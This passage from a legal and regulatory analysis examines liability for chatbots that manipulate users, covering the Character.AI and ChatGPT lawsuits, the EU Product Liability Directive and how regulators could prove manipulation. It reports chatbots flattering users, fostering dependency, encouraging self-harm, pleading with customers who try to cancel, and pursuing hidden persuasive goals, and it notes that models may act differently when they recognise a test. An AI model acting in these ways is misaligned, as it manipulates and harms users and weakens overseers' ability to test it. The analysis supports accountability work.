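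To fill the gap, they suggest that the law could either treat an AI system as if it intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or apply a standard that does not depend on intent, such as reasonable care. In both cases the people and companies that design, deploy and use the system would be responsible, not the system itself. A company should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing an employee with software.

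The last point is the most convincing. If a human support worker begged customers not to leave, the firm could not defend itself by showing that it had hired her only to answer questions. It is hard to see why the firm should be in a better position because it used an AI system instead.

The proposal to presume intent from foreseeable effects is harder to apply to persuasion than to physical accidents. A good argument can be expected to change someone's mind, so a court that followed the proposal would treat honest persuasion and manipulation alike. Laws often use intent to separate the two. Without it, they need another criterion, such as false statements, pressure or the concealment of important facts.

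It is also unclear what a reasonable chatbot is. A court could compare the chatbot with a careful employee, but chatbots make different mistakes and may repeat the same mistake thousands of times a day. It could instead compare the chatbot with competing products, but then the standard would rise every few months, and an entire industry could be careless in the same way. Some intent requirements protect free speech, as in American incitement law, and replacing them with an objective standard could weaken that protection.

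Ayres and Balkin's premise that AI systems have no intentions conflicts with Franklin, Tomei and Gorman's theory, which finds intent in a system that plans its influence. The conflict has limited effect on liability, because Ayres and Balkin would hold people and companies responsible either way. A more practical problem is that an objective standard does not settle which company in the supply chain should pay. Their approach works best where the law already recognises the harm, as when someone is hospitalised.

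### From accident to recklessness

A company that could not have known about a danger may have done nothing wrong. A company that should have known is negligent, and one that knows and does nothing may be reckless. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a person is reckless if they know of a risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to others, and fail to take a precaution that is so small a burden compared with the risk that the failure shows indifference.

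Suppose the provider in the medication case receives a complaint in March that its assistant told a user to stop taking a drug. In April, a safety researcher at the company finds 40 similar conversations and proposes a filter that would take a week to build. In May, managers postpone the filter to release a new feature on time. If the man enters hospital in June, his lawyers can show that the provider knew of the danger and could have reduced it with a week's work, so they no longer have to argue about what it should have discovered.

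A California court can add punitive damages if there is clear and convincing evidence that a company consciously disregarded people's safety. Usually an officer, director or managing agent must have been involved, so a complaint that only a junior employee read may not be enough. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank. There was evidence that managers knew of the danger from crash tests and decided against inexpensive improvements.

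Warnings can also come from outside the company. In 2025, a coalition of attorneys general called on the industry to address sycophantic and delusional chatbot replies, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Such a general warning makes it harder for a provider to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger, though it does not prove that the provider knew of a particular defect. A company that avoids testing for the danger after such a warning risks looking indifferent.

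### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Under product liability law, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. The best-known case against a chatbot company concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months in romantic and sexual conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, especially one modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. In their last conversation, that chatbot urged him to come home to it.

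Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in federal court in October 2024 over her son's death. She brought strict product liability claims for defective design and failure to warn, and claims for negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment, deceptive and unfair trade practices, and intentional infliction of emotional distress. She argued that the company had released a dangerously human-like product to children without proper safeguards. Only the emotional distress claim required her to show that someone intended the chatbot to hurt her son or was reckless about that risk.

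Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case in January 2025. According to slides on chatbot liability from George Mason University (2026), it argued that the First Amendment prohibits such claims against media and technology companies over allegedly harmful speech. Judge Anne Conway rejected most of the motion in May 2025, though she dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Futurism quotes her finding that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

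Conway treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expression in it. The lack of an effective age check is a defect in the app. Unsolicited persuasion is harder to classify, because a harmful message is expression but the tendency to produce it may be a design flaw. A claim that a company's training rewarded emotional attachment would probably count as one about a defect in the app, but a claim that one sentence was too persuasive probably would not.

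Courts ask whether a particular feature resembles something product liability law already regulates, such as a warning or a safeguard, instead of deciding whether all software is a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes this feature-by-feature approach, including in litigation over social media. Even a company that eventually wins may first have to disclose its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments.

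Google said it was a separate company and had not designed or managed the app. Garcia pointed out that the founders had developed the underlying technology while working at Google, that Google supplied computing services to their company, and that it had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired both founders in 2024. Conway let Garcia's claims against Google continue, including claims that Google had supplied a component of the product and substantially participated in integrating it, and that it had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing.

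The component theory could matter for any company that supplies models to others. The maker of a component is not normally liable when another company builds a dangerous product around it. The maker may be liable if the component itself was defective or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the product. Sending engineers to help design a companion chatbot would be stronger evidence of substantial participation than selling standard access to a model.

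Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so her ruling did not establish that the app was defective or had caused the death. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that she refused in July 2025 to certify an immediate appeal. Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google in January 2026, on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the evidence, and no appeals court decided whether the chatbot was a product or whether its output was speech.

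### Raine and the coordinated California cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam's death. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. They also allege that it discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about suicide methods. Their claims include strict liability, negligence and wrongful death.

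The parents argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). California has a second test for defective design, from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Once an injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This test could help plaintiffs in cases about sycophancy, because OpenAI would have to justify the features that made the model flattering, and it has called the flattery in its April 2025 update a mistake.

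OpenAI denied in November 2025 that it had caused Adam's death. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use, for example by getting around its safety measures. Repeated referrals to a crisis service are evidence of care, but they don't fully rebut the claim if the same chatbot also gave dangerous replies. A company can also foresee that a distressed teenager will not follow its terms.

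In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated *Raine* and 11 other cases as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, proceeding number 5431. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and one other claimant opposed it. The order stayed all 12 cases, including any challenges to the complaints, until a coordinating judge was assigned. The people who asked for coordination alleged that ChatGPT fostered dependency by remembering intimate details, using human-like mannerisms, flattering users, being constantly available and insisting on continuing conversations.

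The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) covers eight of the cases. Five are about deaths, and only two of the people who died were minors. The claimants in the other three are suing for themselves. One of them, Allan Brooks, alleges that ChatGPT persuaded him he had made a great mathematical discovery. His case may be the most relevant to unsolicited persuasion, because he says he was a healthy adult and did not hold this false belief until the chatbot led him into it.

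The proceeding has grown to 19 coordinated lawsuits, according to The Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*, and Bernard and Hendrix reported that lawyers expected four more, filed in October 2026, to join. No court seems to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it was defective. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". If the court agrees, the claimants could lose their strict liability claims and would then have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

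In a related federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions about plots against him. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause the case because his mother's estate was already suing in state court. The judge refused in April 2026, and Courthouse News reports that he accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) adds that he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle every issue. The decision was procedural, but a second court may now rule on the same theories of liability.

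### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US statute from 1996, protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of information provided by someone else. This is why people usually cannot sue a social network over another user's post. The protection does not apply if the service helped create or develop the content.

A company that runs a chatbot has difficulty attributing the chatbot's replies to somebody else, because the chatbot composes them. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside Section 230's protection for third-party content, though the Court did not decide the point. A company has a better argument if its chatbot only quotes a web page or repeats a user's own words. The defence is unlikely to cover unsolicited persuasion, because neither the user nor any outside author supplied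 the plea or the advice.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. American courts are still debating whether software is a product. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Unless its maker later modifies it substantially, an assistant already on the market before that date stays under the 1985 directive, which does not clearly cover software.

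The injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but need not prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider foreseeable uses and the effect of a product's ability to keep learning. Under one explanatory passage, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. A provider therefore could not escape liability merely by showing that it did not expect its assistant's advice.

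The directive covers only these kinds of damage:

1. Death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to a person's mental health.
2. Damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work.
3. The loss or corruption of data, unless people use the data for professional purposes.

Losses that result from such damage, like lost earnings, also count. Money spent on an unwanted subscription does not count, nor does a changed political opinion.

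If the injured person presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company does not comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

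The manufacturer of the finished product is liable, and so is the manufacturer of a defective component, such as a model inside a chatbot. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them, and no contract can remove that right. A manufacturer can agree not to seek reimbursement from a small business that supplied it with defective software, but this doesn't affect the injured person's rights.

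Two defences could defeat claims about persuasion. In most member states, a company can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Each published study of manipulative chatbots weakens that argument. The other defence is that the claim concerns information, not a product. An Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. In 2021, the CJEU held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

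A provider could compare its assistant's medical advice to that column, and under the new directive too, information is not a product. But a newspaper prints advice that a person wrote, whereas an assistant generates its advice as part of its normal operation. A tendency to urge people to stop taking their medicine is therefore better described as a fault in the software. The CJEU has not yet had to decide between these views.

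The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove negligence and other fault-based claims involving AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement on it. Negligence claims therefore still depend on each member state's law, and only product liability claims benefit from the new presumptions.

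### A defendant that may be unable to pay

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, nine months after it agreed to settle with Garcia. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). Besides facing lawsuits, the company was still losing 8 to 9 million dollars a month in August (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026).

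According to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), an investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app with a bid worth more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion of the bid at $24.7 million. Disney is to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for some of the company's legal claims. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

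An American bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits against the company. Lenders with security over its assets are paid first, and people with injury claims usually share what remains with other unsecured creditors. If $25 million remained for creditors owed $250 million, each would receive ten cents on the dollar, so a family with a $5 million claim would get $500,000. Insurance might pay more. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) found that the early court filings it reviewed did not explain what would happen to the lawsuits.

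A bankruptcy court can generally let a buyer take a company's assets free of old claims, so injured users may be unable to sue the new owner over past harm. The 40 attorneys general who filed a notice in the case also warned that Character.AI's restrictions on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. The company responded to some of these concerns by excluding the accounts of users under 18 from the sale. Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, reports that more than 2.1 million American accounts belonged to registered minors.

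Strict liability is worth little against a company without money or insurance. Injured people therefore have a strong reason to sue larger companies elsewhere in the chain, as Garcia did with Google, even when those companies are less directly connected to the harm. The Product Liability Directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims whose defendant is insolvent.

### Liability in the three cases

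In the subscription case, the streaming firm should normally be liable to the customer if the plea was an aggressive practice. It may recover some of the cost from the supplier, subject to their contract, but probably not if the firm's own fine-tuning taught the chatbot to plead. Negligence and product liability law do not help the customer, because she has lost only money.

In the medication case, the provider is the natural defendant because it developed the assistant and offered it directly to the man. A negligence claim would be strong if the provider had received warnings and weaker if the man's case was the first of its kind. Under the Product Liability Directive, the man would not have to prove carelessness if the assistant came onto the market late enough and the court treated the advice as a software defect. If the provider had built the assistant on another company's model, the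 man could also sue that company, but he would have to show that the model itself was defective.

The man's own conduct could reduce his compensation. If his losses were 40,000 euros and a court found him 25% responsible because he had ignored his doctor's clear warning, he would receive 30,000 euros. The reduction should be smaller if the assistant had undermined his trust in that doctor.

In the election case, probably nobody owes the woman compensation, because she has suffered no injury, property damage or lost data. Proving how the assistant acquired its political slant would not change that. The provider, the only company involved, may still have to answer to regulators if it neglected its duties to manage risks to elections.

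## What a regulator would have to prove

A regulator can sometimes win a case with very little evidence. In the Hungarian cable case, one wrong date given to one customer was enough. Persuasion that nobody planned is usually harder to prove, because the wording varies between conversations and there is no memo or instruction to explain it.

A complete case would have five parts.

| What the regulator has to prove | Main evidence |
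|---|---|
| The system used a technique and did not merely make a mistake | Transcripts and repeated tests |
| The technique changed people's decisions, or was likely to | A controlled comparison |
| Harm followed, or was likely to follow | Billing records, medical records and complaints |
| The company could have foreseen the problem | Internal tests, complaints and release decisions |
| The behaviour came from a particular model, prompt or fine-tune | Version records and logs |

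Few laws require a regulator to prove all five. Under the European directive on unfair commercial practices, an authority does not usually have to show that the company could have foreseen anything. Under ROSCA, the American statute on online subscriptions, the FTC can win by showing that customers had no simple way to cancel. The AI Act's ban on manipulation comes closest to requiring all five, at least on the European Commission's reading, which includes foreseeable harm and a plausible causal link.

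### A technique or a mistake

A regulator would naturally start with transcripts, but one transcript is rarely enough to show whether a chatbot used a technique, because language models choose their words partly at random. An investigator should therefore repeat the same request many times. If a chatbot pleads with the user in 150 of 500 test cancellations, the estimated rate is about 30%, give or take four percentage points.

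When the behaviour occurs also matters. If the same chatbot pleads in only two of 500 conversations about billing, the pleading is probably a response to customers who try to leave. The direction of its errors matters too. A chatbot that is merely unreliable about cancellation dates will sometimes put them too early and sometimes too late. If 95 out of 100 wrong dates keep customers paying for longer, chance is not a plausible explanation.

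Someone also has to decide which replies count as manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model search for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. On clear examples, its labels matched those of outside experts 95% of the time. On a harder set with many borderline replies, it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. In a small sample of these harder replies, experts and lay raters agreed no more often than chance.

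A company would use such disagreements in its defence. A regulator can reduce them by counting something more concrete than manipulation, such as replies in which a customer asks to cancel and the chatbot says it will be sad. Two trained people could label the replies separately and report how often they agreed.

### What a clean test leaves open

The company may respond with tests of its own. Suppose it ran 3,000 test conversations and found no manipulative reply in any of them. If the true rate of manipulative conversations is *p*, the probability that all 3,000 come out clean is

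(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001, or 0.1%. The test therefore rules out rates above about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but not rates below that. At a rate of 0.1%, a chatbot that holds 10 million conversations a day would manipulate users in 10,000 of them. To lower the limit to one in a million, the company would need about 3 million tests with no manipulation.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, makes the same point about its alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". But the calculation only shows how much confidence a clean result justifies. It does not help a regulator prove a violation, because the true rate could also be zero.

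The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. If each test lasts three messages and the chatbot starts giving medical advice only after several weeks, even 3 million clean tests would provide little evidence about the medication case.

### Whether the technique changed decisions

The best evidence of an effect is a controlled comparison. The firm could randomly assign customers who want to cancel to either the current chatbot or a version without the pleading, and compare how many stay. Random assignment matters because the chatbot may plead mostly with customers who hesitate, and they are more likely to stay anyway.

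The shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* is a good model for the evidence a regulator would need. In its two studies, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a real catalogue in which the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. Of those who used an ordinary search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote those books.

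The researchers also tested a chatbot that listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 26.8% of its users chose one. This comparison is more useful to a regulator because both groups used a chatbot, so the gap of 34.4 percentage points came from the persuasion, not the convenience or novelty of a chat.

Pleading that nobody planned would probably have a much smaller effect, which takes a larger experiment to detect. Suppose 30% of customers stay when the chatbot is neutral and 33% stay when it pleads. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of finding an effect that does not exist, and want an 80% chance of finding one that does. The standard formula then gives the number of people needed in each group:

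*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.33 × 0.67) ÷ (0.33 − 0.30)² ≈ 3,760

The figures 1.96 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The experiment would need about 7,520 people in total. By the same formula, about 29 people per group would be enough to detect the gap between the two chatbots in the book experiment.

An effect of three percentage points can still be worth a lot of money. If a million customers a year ask the chatbot to cancel, it keeps 30,000 who would otherwise have left, and together they pay 450,000 euros a month.

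A regulator would struggle to recruit 7,520 people who are about to cancel the same streaming service, but the firm already has them as customers. The firm may have run the comparison while choosing between versions of the chatbot. If it has not, a regulator could ask it to switch off the chatbot's pleading for a random half of its customers, which exposes nobody to additional pressure. Comparing cancellations before and after the firm changed its chatbot would be weaker evidence, because a price rise or a popular new series in the same month could explain the difference.

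### Experiments on instructed persuasion

The largest experiments on persuasion by chatbots concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports experiments on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. The researchers told 19 language models to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

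One version of GPT-4o moved opinions 8.62 points further than the control condition did, and a later version moved them 11.76 points. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. Conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. A regulator who showed a panel of consumers only the chatbot's messages might therefore underestimate their effect in a live conversation.

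The study also found that models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims. Telling one model to make up information increased its share of inaccurate claims but did not make it significantly more persuasive. This complicates a deception case. If an assistant makes 25 claims and five are false, a regulator's experiment might prove that the conversation changed people's minds without proving that the false claims did. The regulator would also need to test an assistant that makes only the 20 true claims.

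Akbulut and colleagues addressed a similar problem by measuring separately how often a model manipulates and whether it succeeds. Their nine studies used Google's Gemini 3 Pro. One group of participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative cues. A second group talked to a model that had the hidden goal but was instead told not to deceive anyone. A third group read information cards that favoured one side.

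In the conversations about public policy, manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to use them and 8.8% of replies from the other model. The researchers then counted how many of the participants who were neutral or already leaned towards the model's position moved at least halfway from their first rating to full agreement.

| Condition | Moved at least halfway: public policy | Moved at least halfway: finance |
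|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal and instructions to manipulate | 56% | 49% |
| Hidden goal only | 55% | 42% |
| Information cards | 47% | 17% |

In public policy, the model that manipulated more than three times as often was hardly more successful, but in finance the instructions to manipulate made a significant difference. Appeals to guilt and fear were correlated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour, but may not have caused it. The streaming firm could cite that finding to argue that its chatbot's guilt trips don't work.

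A regulator cannot assume that results from another country apply in its own. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

Because the researchers gave the models a goal, none of these results shows how often a model would use such techniques unprompted. Akbulut and colleagues came closest in a side experiment where the model had no persuasive goal and only helped simulated users reach a decision. Manipulative cues appeared in 1.9% of its replies. That figure is hard to interpret, because an automated judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 50 would produce about the same rate even if the model never manipulated anyone. The studies of unprompted persuasion discussed earlier are more relevant, but most did not measure what happened to real users.

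Laboratory conditions could also make the effect look larger or smaller than it is in ordinary use. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up long political conversations outside a survey. But a nine-minute conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot may understate the influence of an assistant that someone has trusted for months. Researchers also cannot ethically let participants come to serious harm. The health studies by Akbulut and colleagues used fictitious supplements and small bonuses, so they provide no direct evidence about a patient who stops taking a real drug.

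### Harm

In the subscription case, billing records show who asked to cancel, who stayed and how long they kept paying. Viewing records would also help, because a customer who kept paying for ten months and watched nothing probably gained little from staying.

The regulator should count as victims only the customers who stayed because of the pleading. If 33% stay with the pleading and 30% would have stayed without it, the pleading changed the decision of one in 11 of those who stayed. Out of 100,000 customers who asked to cancel, 33,000 would stay and pay a total of 495,000 euros a month, but only 45,000 euros of that would be due to the pleading. The comparison cannot identify which 3,000 customers the chatbot kept, so it is much better evidence for a fine than for individual refunds.

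Complaints are likely to understate the harm, because people who do not notice the influence, or who are content with the result, have no reason to write to a regulator. In the book experiment, only 22.3% of people whose chatbot openly promoted sponsored books said they had noticed any bias. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who preferred keeping their book to taking a dollar fell by only about five percentage points.

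Proving physical harm requires medical evidence. A doctor would have to explain whether stopping the drug caused the hospital stay or whether the illness could have worsened anyway. Dates matter too, because if the man had already skipped doses before the assistant first mentioned the drug, the provider would have a strong argument that the assistant didn't cause the harm.

### What the company could have foreseen

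Evidence of foresight is mostly in the company's own files. An investigator would want the test plans and results, the complaints, staff messages about them, and the record of who approved the release. From these, the investigator could work out who knew what and when.

A regulator can look at what a provider's test plan leaves out. If a provider knew from its usage figures that many people asked its assistant about medicines, but tested only single questions and answers, it overlooked an obvious risk. A regulator can also compare the provider's tests with those of its competitors. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation and published results, so another large developer could hardly claim that such tests are impossible. OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra, simulating its deployment on internal coding work to forecast misaligned behaviour. A small firm that buys a finished chatbot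 could not reasonably be expected to do the same.

Investigators should allow for hindsight bias. If a support team receives 2,000 complaints a week and three mention a clingy chatbot, a reasonable manager might miss them. The same three complaints are stronger evidence if an employee collected them in a report and recommended a fix. Some violations, such as misleading statements under European consumer law, do not require proof of foresight, but evidence of it can still affect the size of the penalty.

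### Tracing the behaviour

The regulator must also prove that it tested the same version of the system that talked to the customer, because versions with the same name can behave differently. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size but that OpenAI had trained differently after the initial stage. The later version was more persuasive, and the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower. If a regulator tests a chatbot in December to investigate a conversation from March, the firm can reply that it has since replaced the model.

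The records should therefore identify the exact model version, the hidden instructions, any fine-tuning, the filters and what the chatbot remembered about the customer. With all of these, an investigator can rebuild the chatbot and change one part at a time. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Model | Hidden instructions | Test cancellations with a plea |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's original model | Neutral | 1% |
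| Supplier's original model | The streaming firm's | 2% |
| Fine-tuned model | Neutral | 28% |
| Fine-tuned model | The streaming firm's | 30% |

In this example the fine-tuning is almost entirely responsible, so the regulator would next ask which company did it. If the streaming firm's instructions had been responsible instead, the regulator would look more closely at what the firm had asked for.

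These records may not exist. The AI Act's detailed logging duties apply to high-risk systems, and an ordinary support chatbot is not one. Data protection law also discourages companies from keeping personal conversations longer than they need to. A firm can therefore lawfully delete the evidence before anyone complains, so regulators have reason to send preservation requests early.

### How regulators gather evidence in practice

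Rossi and Parkin (2026), in *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, interviewed nine practitioners in the European Union about their work on dark patterns. Six worked for consumer or data protection agencies, and the others for a policy-making organisation, a non-governmental organisation and a business. The interviews covered websites and apps rather than chatbots, but much of what the practitioners described would apply to both.

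An investigation often starts with a broad sweep of websites, sometimes thousands. Staff then select a few for closer study, gather more information, and match what they find to a particular legal provision. They may write to the company before considering a fine, and some check later whether it has made the changes. Regulators' capacity is severely limited, and one official said that they "cannot fine 30,000 businesses even in 100 years".

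The practitioners collect time-stamped screenshots and recordings, and supplement them with written requests, interviews, expert opinions and dawn raids (unannounced inspections of a company's offices). One spoke of a "chain of proof", meaning that the authority must be able to account for its evidence from the first capture to the courtroom. Many research tools for detecting dark patterns do not record when they captured a page, so their results are useful as leads but weak as evidence. Some companies block visits from government internet addresses.

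Several practitioners doubted whether they could rely on a language model's output in legal proceedings, partly because models make things up. Another practitioner was surprised that a model had found more possible dark patterns than the agency's staff, and thought many of its suggestions were worth considering. None believed that a legal process could rely on automated tools alone.

A regulator investigating a chatbot could sensibly use a model to sort a million transcripts, then have people read the ones it flags and a random sample of the rest. Investigators would also have to record whole conversations as they happen, along with the account's settings and history.

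A high score on a research benchmark would not be enough either. The practitioners cared less about whether something counted as a dark pattern than about which legal provision it violated. Even after a finding that a model shows "manipulative tendencies", the authority would have to prove, for example, that the streaming firm's chatbot made it disproportionately hard to end a contract.

### Powers to obtain documents, logs and models

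*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* points out that these systems are hard to audit without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. Whether a regulator can get that access depends on which law it is enforcing.

In the European Union, national market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act's bans with powers that legislators originally wrote for physical products. They can demand documents and technical information, inspect premises without warning, and obtain a product under a false identity to test it. They can also demand access to software built into a product if they need it to check compliance. The AI Act adds an explicit right to see training data and, under stricter conditions, source code, but only for high-risk systems. A company that runs a support chatbot could therefore dispute how much of the model it must hand over.

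The AI Office has clearer powers over general-purpose models. It can evaluate one through the interface that business customers use or through further technical means, including source code. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can order a very large platform or search engine to explain its algorithms and give access to them. In cross-border consumer cases, national authorities can demand relevant data from any trader, inspect its premises and make test purchases under a false identity.

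In the United States, the FTC can send a company a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena and can require documents, written answers and testimony. If the company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The FTC cannot carry out dawn raids, and the statute does not expressly let it run experiments on a company's internal model, but it can use the public product as any customer would. Once it has filed a lawsuit, it can also ask under court rules to inspect and test relevant material, which could include an old version of the model. State attorneys general have similar powers to demand documents under their own laws.

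In both places, companies can object that a request is too broad or covers confidential advice from their lawyers. Trade secrets usually justify restricting who sees the material, but not withholding it.

### Private conversations

Unlike an advertisement, a conversation with a chatbot is usually visible only to the user and the company. Users can give their transcripts to a regulator, just as many claimants against OpenAI have used theirs in lawsuits. These transcripts can prove what happened to those users, but they are weak evidence of how common the behaviour is, because people with bad experiences are more likely to come forward.

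A random sample of conversations from the company's servers is better evidence of frequency, but it contains other people's private information. In the copyright lawsuit that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that this would invade its users' privacy, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. A regulator could ask for far fewer, because 10,000 random conversations about cancellation should include about 100 pleas even if the chatbot pleaded with only one customer in 100.

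Personalisation makes the regulator's own tests less reliable. A new test account has no history, so the chatbot may treat it differently from a lonely customer who has used it for months. Investigators can create accounts with invented histories and use other AI models to play the customers, so that weeks of conversation can be run quickly. But simulated users do not behave like real ones. In the DeepMind research, the model instructed to manipulate used manipulative cues in 64.5% of its replies to simulated users, compared with 30.3% for real people. Simulations are therefore better for finding a problem than for estimating how often it occurs.

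Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. OpenAI acknowledges that this limits its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra. Regulators should therefore compare their test results with records of real use.

### Evidence that would suffice in the three cases

In the subscription example, a European consumer authority would have a good case with a random sample of transcripts in which the chatbot kept pleading after customers had clearly asked to cancel, and a recording showing that they had no easier way to cancel. It would also have to explain why this was likely to sway an average consumer. It would not need evidence of the firm's intentions or a large experiment, but a comparison between versions of the chatbot would strengthen its explanation, especially if the firm claimed that nobody takes such pleas seriously. For an unfairness claim in the United States,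 the FTC would add billing records to show that the total loss was substantial.

In the medication case, a regulator would need the man's complete conversations, because isolated messages could look harmless. An authority relying on the AI Act's ban would also use his medical records and a doctor's opinion on why he fell ill. It would then test the same version of the assistant with simulated patients over several weeks. If the assistant urged 12 out of 400 simulated patients to stop taking a prescribed drug, the provider would struggle to argue that the man's case was a one-off.

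The authority would also need to identify the technique, such as false claims about the drug or repeated attempts to undermine his trust in his doctor. It could use internal records to show that the provider knew people used the assistant for health questions and had not tested it properly. If the man sued the provider under the new Product Liability Directive, legal presumptions might fill some gaps in his evidence, but they would not help an authority seeking a fine under the AI Act.

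In the election case, none of the laws discussed here clearly makes it unlawful for the assistant's arguments to have changed the woman's vote, even if she could prove that they did. A regulator could more realistically try to prove that the assistant had a consistent slant and that its provider had neglected a duty to check for one.

Investigators could give the assistant 2,000 pairs of news articles to summarize, with each pair identical except that the parties' names are swapped. If it volunteered arguments for one party in 400 summaries and for the other in only 60, the news itself could not plausibly explain the difference. The regulator would compare this result with the provider's own risk assessment, or with its advertising if it had promised neutral summaries, and would not need to find out how anyone voted.
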